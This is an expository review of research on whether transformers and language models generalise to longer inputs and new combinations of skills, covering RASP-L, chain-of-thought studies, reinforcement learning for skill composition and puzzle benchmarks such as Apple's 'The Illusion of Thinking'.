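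Attention to the relevant symbol can also weaken as the input grows. The usual formula, softmax, converts each symbol's score into a weight above zero. Suppose the relevant symbol scores 5 and all the others score 0. The relevant symbol gets $e^5/(e^5+7)$, or about 95%, of the total weight among 8 symbols, but only 13% among 1,024. Hashemi and colleagues replaced softmax with a function based on taking the maximum. In one selection task, its attention stayed sharp on inputs of 1,024 items after training on 8, while softmax attention spread out.

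### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general rule for which tasks extend to longer inputs. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one or checking which of two comes first. They conjectured that a transformer which has mastered its training distribution is likely to generalise to longer inputs if:

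1. a single transformer can solve the task at every length;
2. a short RASP-L program describes the solution;
3. the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training distribution.

This is another inductive bias towards simplicity, with simplicity measured by the length of a program suited to transformers. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the RASP-L conjecture predicts the result correctly but the low-degree bias that Abbe and colleagues studied gives the wrong prediction. The third condition also matters, because networks trained to count on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

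The conjecture fitted all seven tasks. However, Zhou and colleagues classed a task as hard when they couldn't find a short program for it, and one might still exist. A better test was to change the hard tasks so that shorter programs would solve them.

For addition, they labelled digits of the same place value with the same letter and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9". The labels make matching digits easy to find, and reversing the answer lets the network work out each carry as it goes. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With the answer in its normal order, the labels were enough for random sums, which have mostly short carries, but sums with long carries also required more varied training data, in which long carries were as common as short ones.

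For parity, Zhou and colleagues had the network write the running answer after each 1. Given "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0", it starts with + for even, writes − after c and + after d, and answers "even". Most networks trained on rows of more than 35 bits were perfect on rows of 50. These gains are useful, but rows of 50 are not much longer than rows of 35 or 40.

### Proving which tasks extend

Later researchers replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. Its main operation counts how many earlier positions meet a condition. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, state the formal conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on a task if and only if some C-RASP program solves it. One direction has been proved, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that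 the proof assumes an idealised learner that trains on ever longer inputs.

The proof also doesn't establish how long the training examples must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general, even for transformers with two layers. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, such a length can be calculated, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

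The conjecture also seems to make a false prediction. A C-RASP program can solve parity for rows with at most 50 ones by checking whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The conjecture therefore implies that transformers should generalise to longer rows, but in experiments they don't. Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by the number of examples the task may need. Their upper bound on this number grows exponentially with $k$, the largest number of ones allowed. For the easier task of checking whether a row has more than $k$ ones, the bound grows only polynomially, and networks generalised much better on tasks of this kind. The bounds agree with the experiments, but an upper bound can't prove that parity needs so many examples.

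Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP and six other theories with the behaviour of trained networks. None fitted all the results. C-RASP wrongly predicted failure on a task that requires several look-ups in a row, because it cannot direct attention according to content. Across the theories, predictions that a task would be hard were more reliable than predictions that it would be easy, since a solution can exist without training finding it.

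A theory can correctly predict that a model will fail but be wrong about why. On parity, transformers failed to fit their training data, which points to a problem with the training procedure, although several of the theories attribute the failure to limits on what a transformer can represent. Altabaa and colleagues also found that pretrained language models behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch. So neither these theories nor the results from small models can be applied directly to large models.

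### Networks that repeat a step

Another remedy is to change the model's design to give longer problems more computation. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that looping improved results on addition, parity and copying when training also matched the number of passes to the problem.

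*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested loops on tasks that require tracking a changing state. Loops extended the range of sequence lengths much further than adding parameters to an ordinary transformer did, but accuracy still fell towards chance on much longer sequences. The best results also depended on giving the network each operation as a single symbol.

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested much longer problems with a network built for such tasks. Every position uses the same rule to update itself from its neighbours, and the network repeats the rule until nothing changes. It also rounds its internal values so that small errors can't build up. After training on 16-digit sums, it scored 100% on sums with a million digits. The design closely matches column addition, where each column needs only its own digits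 and a carry from the neighbouring column. The result shows that a network can learn a rule from short examples and apply it to far longer ones, but the designer supplied much of what makes this possible.

### When written steps help and when they hurt

Written steps helped with parity and the logic problems, but when Zhou and colleagues added natural-looking steps to the task of finding the most common symbol, results on longer inputs got worse. Producing those steps took a more complicated program than finding the answer directly.

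Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) examined this question on a much larger scale in *Boule or Baguette?*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute. They generated more than 23 million logic statements, each with a proof that it was true or false. They then fine-tuned pretrained language models, some to write the proof before answering and others to answer directly. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

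| Type of statement | Variety | Better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Any logic statement | Very high | Writing the proof |
| Only "if … then" | High | Writing the proof |
| Is this statement in the list? | Low | Answering directly |
| Do the pigeons fit in the holes? | Low, with very long proofs | Answering directly |

On the pigeon problems, models with 7 billion parameters that answered directly scored up to 50 percentage points higher than those that wrote proofs. The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong answers, but on long problems they often failed to reach an answer. The direct models' lead is therefore weak evidence that they were better at logic. Every answer was also either true or false, and a shortcut that works on a family of similar statements may keep working as the proofs get longer.

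Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a one-layer transformer trained from scratch to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain, such as from A to C when A leads to B and B leads to C. They trained on pairs that were close together and tested on pairs further apart. As the number of separate chains grew, accuracy fell sharply in networks that answered directly but was unaffected in those that first wrote out the chain.

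Longer chains had the opposite effect. Doubling the network's width let it learn chains twice as long when it answered directly, but only about 1.4 times as long when it wrote them out. A longer written chain spreads attention over more symbols, which makes the relevant one harder to pick out. Tong and colleagues don't claim that this also explains why the larger models failed to finish their proofs.

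These results are consistent with those of György and colleagues, whose network succeeded on varied problems of at most six steps. But Tong and colleagues trained their models on proofs written by a fixed search program, including its dead ends. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, can develop shorter or more useful steps of their own.

Models may also be able to avoid very long texts. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that regularly summarise their progress and continue from the summary. On Sudoku puzzles, the total reasoning length varied by orders of magnitude between training and test, but each segment stayed about as long as in training. This is easier than ordinary length generalisation because the model never has to read an unusually long text.

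### How solution length limits success on puzzles

Errors add up over the moves of a puzzle just as they do along a chain of thought. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, express this with a simple formula. If each move goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a solution of $L$ moves succeeds with probability

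$$(1-\varepsilon)^L \approx e^{-\varepsilon L}.$$

They trained small models on four puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the size is the number of discs. The best model was T5, a pretrained transformer with 60 million parameters that they fine-tuned on the puzzles. The table compares the best test scores with what the formula gives for a solution of average length, assuming 1% of moves go wrong.

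| Puzzle | Average moves in the test | Formula with 1% errors | Best test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block World (restacking blocks) | 9 | 92% | 81% |
| River Crossing | 6 | 94% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | 55 | 57% | 0.1% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 596 | 0.2% | 0% |

Solution length can't be the whole explanation, because River Crossing puzzles have the shortest solutions and no model solved any of them, even at the training sizes. Mannem and colleagues point out that a move in Block World depends only on the top of a stack, while a move in River Crossing requires checking everyone on both banks. The Tower of Hanoi result is also weak evidence about long solutions, because the model failed with just two discs, which takes three moves, and the dataset had only 42 puzzles of sizes 1 to 7. The formula therefore gives a ceiling for models that have learned the individual moves, and only the Block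 World model had clearly learned them. Its accuracy declined gradually, from 84% at sizes 8 and 9 to 75% at size 10.

A model can also fail on problems that are shorter than usual. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training text was a million random starting boards, each followed by the moves that solve it. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. It can't have memorised the solutions, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

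Yet when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from being solved, it made several wrong moves and then an illegal one. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained no starting boards this easy.

But every training game passed through a board one move from the solution just before it ended. The text spelled out only the starting board, so the model had to infer later positions from the moves. In almost every test game, the model made the right last move from such a board, but it couldn't find that move when the game started from that board.

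## Experiments on new combinations of known skills

Some test problems combine familiar operations in a new way without being longer than the training problems. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks would handle such combinations reliably. Lake and Baroni made this a standard test in 2018 with SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as "look opposite left twice" into a list of actions. In one version, "jump" appears in training only as a one-word command, and the test combines it with other words. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) ran a similar test, and small transformers got at most about 3% right.

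### Two operations on short strings

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, designed a test of this kind for written reasoning. Their environment, DataAlchemy, uses strings of two to six letters and two basic operations:

- F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY.
- F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

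Each problem gives a string and two operations. The network writes the string after the first operation and then the final answer. For APPL with F1 followed by F2, it should write NCCY and then CCYN. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. The networks got every written step and every answer right on pairs of operations from the training data, but the results were very different on new pairs.

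| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Written step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1F1, F1F2, F2F1 | F2F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1F2, F2F1, F2F2 | F1F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1F2 | F2F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2F1 | F1F2 | 0% | 100% |

The perfect answers in the last two rows are misleading. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a network that always applies them in the order from training, regardless of the order requested, still produces the right string.

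The 0.01% of answers that were correct were right by coincidence. Zhao and colleagues found that they came from strings such as ANAN, for which both operations give NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, have this property.

The results were similar when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models on the same kind of data. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 8.5% of the new combinations right, and Qwen3 with 14 billion got 0.01%. After training only on two-operation problems, both models also scored 0% on one-operation problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

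The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because with only two operations, withholding one pair creates a perfect shortcut. In the second row of the table, whenever F1 comes first in training, F2 comes next. A network can therefore learn to apply F2 after F1 without using the second instruction, and this never causes an error in training. On F1F1, the shortcut gives a correct written step and a wrong answer, the pattern Zhao and colleagues observed. The failure is real, because the training data also showed F1 in second place, after F2. But it is the same kind of failure as in Pointer Value Retrieval, where the withheld digits created a similar shortcut.

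In other tests, the networks scored 0% on an operation that never appeared in training. These scores mean little, since nothing in the data showed what the new symbol stood for. The networks in the last two rows of the table had a similar problem, because they had trained on a single pair of operations and so never had to use the instructions.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string. Unlike F1, reversal gives different results before and after F2. Networks trained on three of the four pairs got 7% to 9% of the problems with the fourth pair entirely right. Networks trained on one order and tested on the other got none right. Each experiment still involved only two operations, so the same shortcuts were available.

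The networks recovered quickly when the fine-tuning data included a few examples of the missing pair. About 15 in every 100,000 examples was generally enough. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But so few examples couldn't have supplied the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings. The networks must already have been able to carry out the operation on most strings, and the new examples mainly taught them when to use it. Recovery was much weaker when the strings contained unfamiliar arrangements of letters, so this explanation doesn't cover all the failures.

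### Whether error must grow with distance

Zhao and colleagues make a more general claim, that the success of chain-of-thought reasoning depends on how far the test is from the training distribution. They support it with a theorem. In the notation used so far, it reads

$$R_Q(h) \le \hat R_P(h) + 2B\,\Delta(P,Q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_P(h)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of an atypical sample. $\Delta(P,Q)$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no examples in common.

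The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, so it can't show that the error must grow. A network that had really learned addition would make no mistakes on six-digit sums after training on five-digit ones, even though the distance between the two distributions is 1. The distance is also 1 when a pair of operations is withheld from training and used as the test. The bound then allows a loss of $2B$, twice the largest possible loss, so it doesn't constrain the results of the experiments on new combinations.

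The proof also has a gap. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random values is likely to be from its expected value. The inequality applies to a network fixed before the examples are drawn. But training chooses the parameters to fit those same examples, so the average loss on them can be far below the expected loss on new ones. The classical bound allows for this through the VC dimension, whereas the theorem has no such term. For instance, even with $P = Q$, a network that memorises its training examples could have zero training loss and a high loss on new examples, which the theorem wrongly rules out.

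A second theorem in the appendix states that accuracy falls exponentially with the number of unfamiliar elements in a problem. Its proof assumes that each unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, so the theorem isn't independent evidence for the claim.

### Variety in images

Other experiments show that success on new combinations depends heavily on the variety of the training data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image-recognition networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as an object's colour and shape. Each attribute had $n$ possible values, and each value appeared in training with only $k$ values of the other attribute. The test used the remaining combinations.

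When each attribute had three values and each value was paired with two others in training, accuracy on seen combinations was close to 100%. On new combinations, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits in different colours fell by about 78%. Adding more pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. When each value was paired with only one other, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on seen ones, even with four times as many pictures.

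Training on more combinations did help. Networks that had seen fewer than 10% of the possible combinations performed no better than chance on the rest. Those that had seen 25% to 75% scored between 60% and 80%, and those that had seen more than 75% scored above 90% on most of the datasets. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training. They did this to find out what the networks could do under favourable conditions.

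They also looked at how the networks represented the pictures internally. Each picture produces a list of numbers, or vector. As the variety of combinations grew, the vector for a picture came closer to being the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. If this holds exactly, a network can work out a combination it has never seen:

$$u_{\text{blue circle}} = u_{\text{blue square}} + u_{\text{red circle}} - u_{\text{red square}}.$$

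Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network represents each combination as an exact sum of sufficiently independent vectors, one for each attribute value, then seeing each value in two combinations is enough to recognise all the others. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 combinations out of 10,000. But their networks developed such vectors only after seeing most of the combinations. Large pretrained image models had them in part, and the best of these models recognised some attributes in new combinations more than 90% of the time but did much worse on others.

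DataAlchemy corresponds to a two-by-two grid. Networks trained on three of the four cells failed on the fourth, even though they had seen 75% of the combinations. The small number of values may be the reason. Uselis and colleagues found that when training left out only one pairing for each value, networks generalised better as the number of values increased. Generalisation therefore seems to depend on how many alternatives a network has to tell apart, as well as on the share of combinations in training.

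### Variety in sentences

Moisio and colleagues found something similar in COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as the object of a sentence, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test uses them as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned".

Earlier studies had found this very hard for transformers, and some researchers blamed the network's design. Moisio and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few kinds of noun phrase for a network to learn that they are interchangeable. They added other kinds one after another, without ever using a phrase like "the pizza in the oven" as the subject.

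| Added to the training data (each row keeps the earlier additions) | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, but more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| "a dog eating a bone" as subject | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase as object | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

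The first row controls for the amount of data. Accuracy stayed at about 2% with 60% more sentences of the original kinds. Verb tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and the small gain from them is well within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 18 percentage points. The invented phrases consist of two nouns joined by a made-up word, so they look a lot like "the dog on a deck". The last gain may come partly from this similarity as well as from variety.

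To separate these influences, Moisio and colleagues generated 120 versions of SCAN, nearly all about the same size. They found the same effect for single words and for whole sentence structures. The networks almost always failed to use "jump" in longer commands when there were no extra verbs, but with 90 made-up verbs added, accuracy reached 93% in some versions. Adding new sentence structures as well reduced accuracy to 76%, probably because each verb then appeared in fewer examples.

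These results count against the claim that distance from the training data determines success. All 120 versions used the same test commands, none of which appeared in training, so the total variation distance was always 1. Accuracy still ranged from almost zero to above 90%. Accuracy even rose with distance on another common measure, which compares how often combinations of words appear in training and in the test. Each added verb made the training data less like the test but gave the network another example of how verbs behave.

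### When a new combination is not a new function

A varied test can also be easier than it looks, because some new combinations are equivalent to ones the network has already learned. Suppose a network has learned to sort the letters of a string and then keep only the vowels. If the test asks it to keep the vowels and then sort them, the instructions are new, but every string has the same correct answer as before. A network that treats the whole sequence as one familiar function will pass without combining the two skills.

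Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that this explains many reported successes. They trained small transformers on sequences of two to six functions that change a six-letter string. Some networks output the answer directly, and others first output the result of each function. They then tested the networks on new sequences of the same length.

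In one set of experiments, the functions were six random tables that replace each letter with another. No two sequences of these tables gave the same overall function. The direct networks scored exactly 0% on new sequences, even with only two functions, while the networks that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect. In another set, the functions were ordinary string operations such as sorting and picking out vowels, and many sequences were equivalent. The direct networks did much better on these. They became nearly perfect when sequences were padded with functions that do nothing, which created exact equivalents.

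Pruthi and colleagues then controlled how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. They had to decide when to count two sequences as equivalent, because many pairs give the same answer for some strings but not others.

| Share of strings on which two sequences must agree to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no equivalents in training | Accuracy when every test sequence has one |
|---|---|---|
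| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Direct networks almost always failed under the strictest separation (top row), but in the bottom row they scored 84% on sequences that supposedly had no equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this score to partial equivalents that the 95% rule doesn't detect. The evidence is strongest for the random tables, where partial equivalence is hardly a concern.

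Pruthi and colleagues found the same effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 to predict the output of real programs. Accuracy rose substantially when training included other programs that computed the same function, and hardly at all otherwise. They point out that they couldn't control for many of the differences between real programs, so equivalence may not be the only cause.

The clearest contrast with DataAlchemy comes from the networks that Pruthi and colleagues trained to write out their steps. Both studies trained small transformers from scratch to write intermediate results and tested them on new combinations of known operations. The networks in DataAlchemy failed almost completely, while those trained by Pruthi and colleagues succeeded almost completely. Pruthi and colleagues used six functions and trained on 80% of the possible sequences, so each function usually appeared before and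 after several others. The network therefore couldn't predict the next function from the previous one and had to use the instructions. This suggests that chain-of-thought reasoning can extend to new combinations, at least when the training data leave no easy alternative to following the instructions.

Even these networks depended on how well training covered each function in each position. Pruthi and colleagues gradually changed how often each function appeared in each position, making some common in training and rare in the test, or the reverse. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference between training and test grew, whether or not the networks wrote out their steps. Abedsoltan and colleagues' parity experiment was an extreme case, in which leaving a single operation out of a single position during training reduced accuracy to chance. The networks also did worse on sequences longer or shorter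 than those in training, partly because changing the length changed how often each function appeared in each position.

### Rewarding skills one at a time

In these experiments, the networks learned from examples with known solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts instead, so it might discover how to combine its skills. Most of the studies below use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

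In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems from 40 automatic generators. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems at a time. They trained the model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that required both.

The model improved a great deal on the separate skills, often scoring above 69%. On one kind of geometry problem, its score rose from 13% to about 80%. On problems that combined skills, it usually improved by only about six percentage points, if at all. Its largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, on two pairs of skills, and replacing either skill in a pair with a related one removed much of the gain.

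One pair shows what the combined problems asked for. The model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4.$$

The two polynomials factor into $(x^3-1)(x^2+1)$ and $(x^2-4)(x^2+1)$, so their greatest common divisor is $x^2+1$. A model can't find this answer by applying one skill to the output of the other. It has to recognise that polynomials can also have common divisors, and that factoring is a way to find one. Sun and colleagues deliberately designed the problems this way. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on this pair of skills, but that result is little evidence about simpler combinations, in which a model only has to apply one skill after another.

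*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that simpler case. Its tasks change a stored collection of data, such as a list of numbers. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the number at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

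He and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of training steps. The first copy usually improved on single operations but made little or no progress on combined tasks. The second copy improved on combined tasks and did about as well as the first, or better, on single operations. They found this pattern in three language models from different developers.

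The comparison slightly favours the second copy, because each combined task contains several operations and so gives more practice. But extra practice can't be the whole explanation. In the hardest tasks, the model had to follow several branches of a calculation and merge their results. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the single operations involved, but the score of the one trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the combined tasks got larger.

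He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to errors adding up along a chain. They also point out that a combined task puts a model in situations that never arise in separate exercises. The model has to work on a list determined by its own earlier steps and carry that list forward while switching between operations. In their tests, the copy trained on single operations stayed close to the untrained model however many switches a task contained.

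### Rewarding combinations

Training that rewards combinations has given better results. In the game Countdown, the player has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the target 45, one solution is $(2+3)\times(4+5)$. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller expressions that the model could reuse elsewhere.

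After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with more numbers than in training and build trees of shapes it had not seen before. It learned shallow, balanced trees first, like the one for 45, and had more trouble with trees in which most of the operations are on the right, such as $2+(3\times(4+5))$. An ability to handle longer problems can't by itself explain the success on unseen shapes. Park and colleagues had set out to distinguish longer problems from new combinations, which studies often treat as the same thing.

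*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reached a positive conclusion. According to He and colleagues, the study shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to nest functions that transform strings, that is, to apply one function to the result of another.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a more mixed result. The model already had the separate skills and had to solve chains of small algebra problems, passing each result to the next problem. When it had also seen worked examples of two-problem chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems led to large improvements. The same training brought no improvement when the model had seen no chains beforehand. The paper describes this as in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

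A simple calculation helps to explain why earlier examples matter. GRPO rewards correct answers but normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, work out the best possible result of this trade-off. Let $Q$ be the starting model's probability of answering a particular question correctly. Under the ideal solution, the new probability is

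$$\frac{aQ}{(1-Q)+aQ},$$

where $a$ is a number greater than 1 that grows as the penalty gets weaker. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a$. For example, suppose $a = 100$. A model that was right 10% of the time would then be right about 92% of the time. A model that was right once in a million attempts would be right only about once in ten thousand, and a model that was never right would stay that way.

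Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but a solution with many steps can be so improbable that training never rewards it.

Ni and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on string operations much like those in DataAlchemy. To test combinations, they used main training data that applied the same operation twice and new problems that applied two different ones. They varied how many of the new problems they mixed into pretraining. They report that, in this and three other kinds of test, reinforcement learning helped with new problems only if pretraining had already covered similar ones well enough.

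They conclude that GRPO sharpens existing abilities and can't discover new ones. The formula supports this only in part, because it treats every question separately. A network uses the same parameters for all questions, so practice on an easy question can raise the probability of solving a harder one. Rajaraman and colleagues' curriculum uses this effect to build up from short problems to long ones. A model that learns to chain two operations may begin to succeed occasionally with three, and the reward can then strengthen those successes.

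### Incentive, coverage and kind of novelty

The positive and negative results are easier to reconcile when one compares what the models practised with what they already knew.

| Study | Known or practised beforehand | Rewarded in training | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | General pretraining | Single operations | Little or no gain |
| He and colleagues | General pretraining | Sequences of operations | Clear gain, shrinking as tasks get longer |
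| *Select and Improve* | Separate skills | Chains of three to five | No gain |
| *Select and Improve* | Separate skills and chains of two | Chains of three to five | Large gain |
| Sun and colleagues | General pretraining | Two skills separately | Usually six points or less |

He and colleagues started from the same model in both cases and changed only the tasks they rewarded, so their comparison shows the effect of incentive. A model can earn full reward on single operations without learning to keep track of a list or switch between operations. In DataAlchemy, part of the incentive was missing. When one of the four pairs was withheld, the networks had to read both instructions if a problem began with one operation, but could ignore the second instruction if it began with the other.

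*Select and Improve* kept the same reward for combining skills but varied what the model had seen before. The reward worked only for the model that had seen chains of two. This fits Ni and colleagues' formula, because a reward has no effect until the model succeeds at least occasionally. Earlier exposure may also explain the disagreement with Yuan and colleagues. A language model has probably seen many nested functions in program code, so it may sometimes combine two skills correctly without special preparation. Nobody has checked this for the models in question, and checking would be hard without access to their pretraining data.

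The kind of novelty matters too. Countdown and the list operations need familiar steps in a new order, whereas Sun and colleagues' combined problems often need an idea that neither skill contains. They went further with a third set of problems, which look like the training problems but call for a different strategy. In training, for example, the model found the roots of a polynomial by trying out fractions. The test included

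$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0,$$

which has no fractions among its roots. The substitution $x = t - 2/t$ turns it into $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, a quadratic equation in $t^5$, and the real solution is $x = 2^{3/5} - 2^{2/5}$. Practice at trying out fractions doesn't suggest this substitution.

On such problems, accuracy after reinforcement learning was often 0%. In one group it rose by ten points, but the model was still using the old method and succeeded only on simple cases where that method worked. In another group, about the rank of a matrix, the model solved 70% of the problems before training. Training raised its score on the ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered its score on the unconventional ones to about 40%. Sun and colleagues think that rewarding the familiar method had made the model less likely to try anything else.

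## Tests of large models on bigger puzzles and unfamiliar tasks

People who test large commercial models can't choose the training data, as they can with small models, and usually don't know what the data contain. So they take a task that a model does well and change its numbers, wording or size, or the language the model has to answer in. If accuracy falls even though the same method would still work, the model may have relied on something familiar in the original task. But the changed task may also simply be harder, so these tests need careful controls.

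### Reworded mathematics problems

Early tests of this kind used school mathematics. GSM8K, a set of word problems from 2021, became a standard test of language models, and its questions and answers are available online. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned some of these problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. The models' accuracy varied between versions, and it dropped when a problem included a clause irrelevant to the answer. Another group wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the same style. Sharma and Chopra report in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) that some models scored up to 8% higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k.

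A likely cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, reports a possible sign of it in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but language models did worse, perhaps because fewer of the 2025 questions were in their training data.

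*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for every test to avoid contamination. Its programs cover 44 tasks, from sums to Sudoku, and can produce more than $10^{15}$ different problems for each. Even if the training data held $10^{12}$ problems of one kind, the chance that it already included a new one would be below one in a thousand. On the ten hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%, while two open models with about 70 billion parameters scored 27% and 33%. GPT-5's overall accuracy was about 17% lower when it couldn't use tools.

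New problems rule out memorised answers, but they can still be in-distribution, as fresh five-digit sums were for the adder. Some of the variety in these tests is also superficial, such as different labels for the pegs in the Tower of Hanoi. Srivastava and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because a general method learned from similar problems is the ability they want to measure.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

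*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple published in June 2025, instead varied the size of the problem, using four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get larger.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $N$ discs to another peg | $2^N - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers in a row with one free space | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
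| River Crossing | Take $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river in a small boat | 11 for $N = 3$ |
| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ blocks into given stacks | Depends on the arrangement |

In River Crossing, an actor may not be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move.

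On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote much less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero.

The reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew. Near the point of collapse, the chains unexpectedly became shorter, although most were still well below the token limit. The shortening was most noticeable in OpenAI's o3-mini and less so in Claude.

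The researchers also put a complete solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

The number of moves doesn't explain all the failures. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

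Marcus took the study as evidence that reasoning models still don't reason reliably beyond their training distribution, although he allowed in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that networks handle such shifts somewhat better than they did in 1998. Goedecke objected in a blog post that developers had trained these models on mathematics and code, so puzzles might not be a fair measure of their reasoning. He also wasn't surprised that giving the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference, because it already appears many times in training data. The Apple researchers also supplied the method for Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar, and it didn't help there either.

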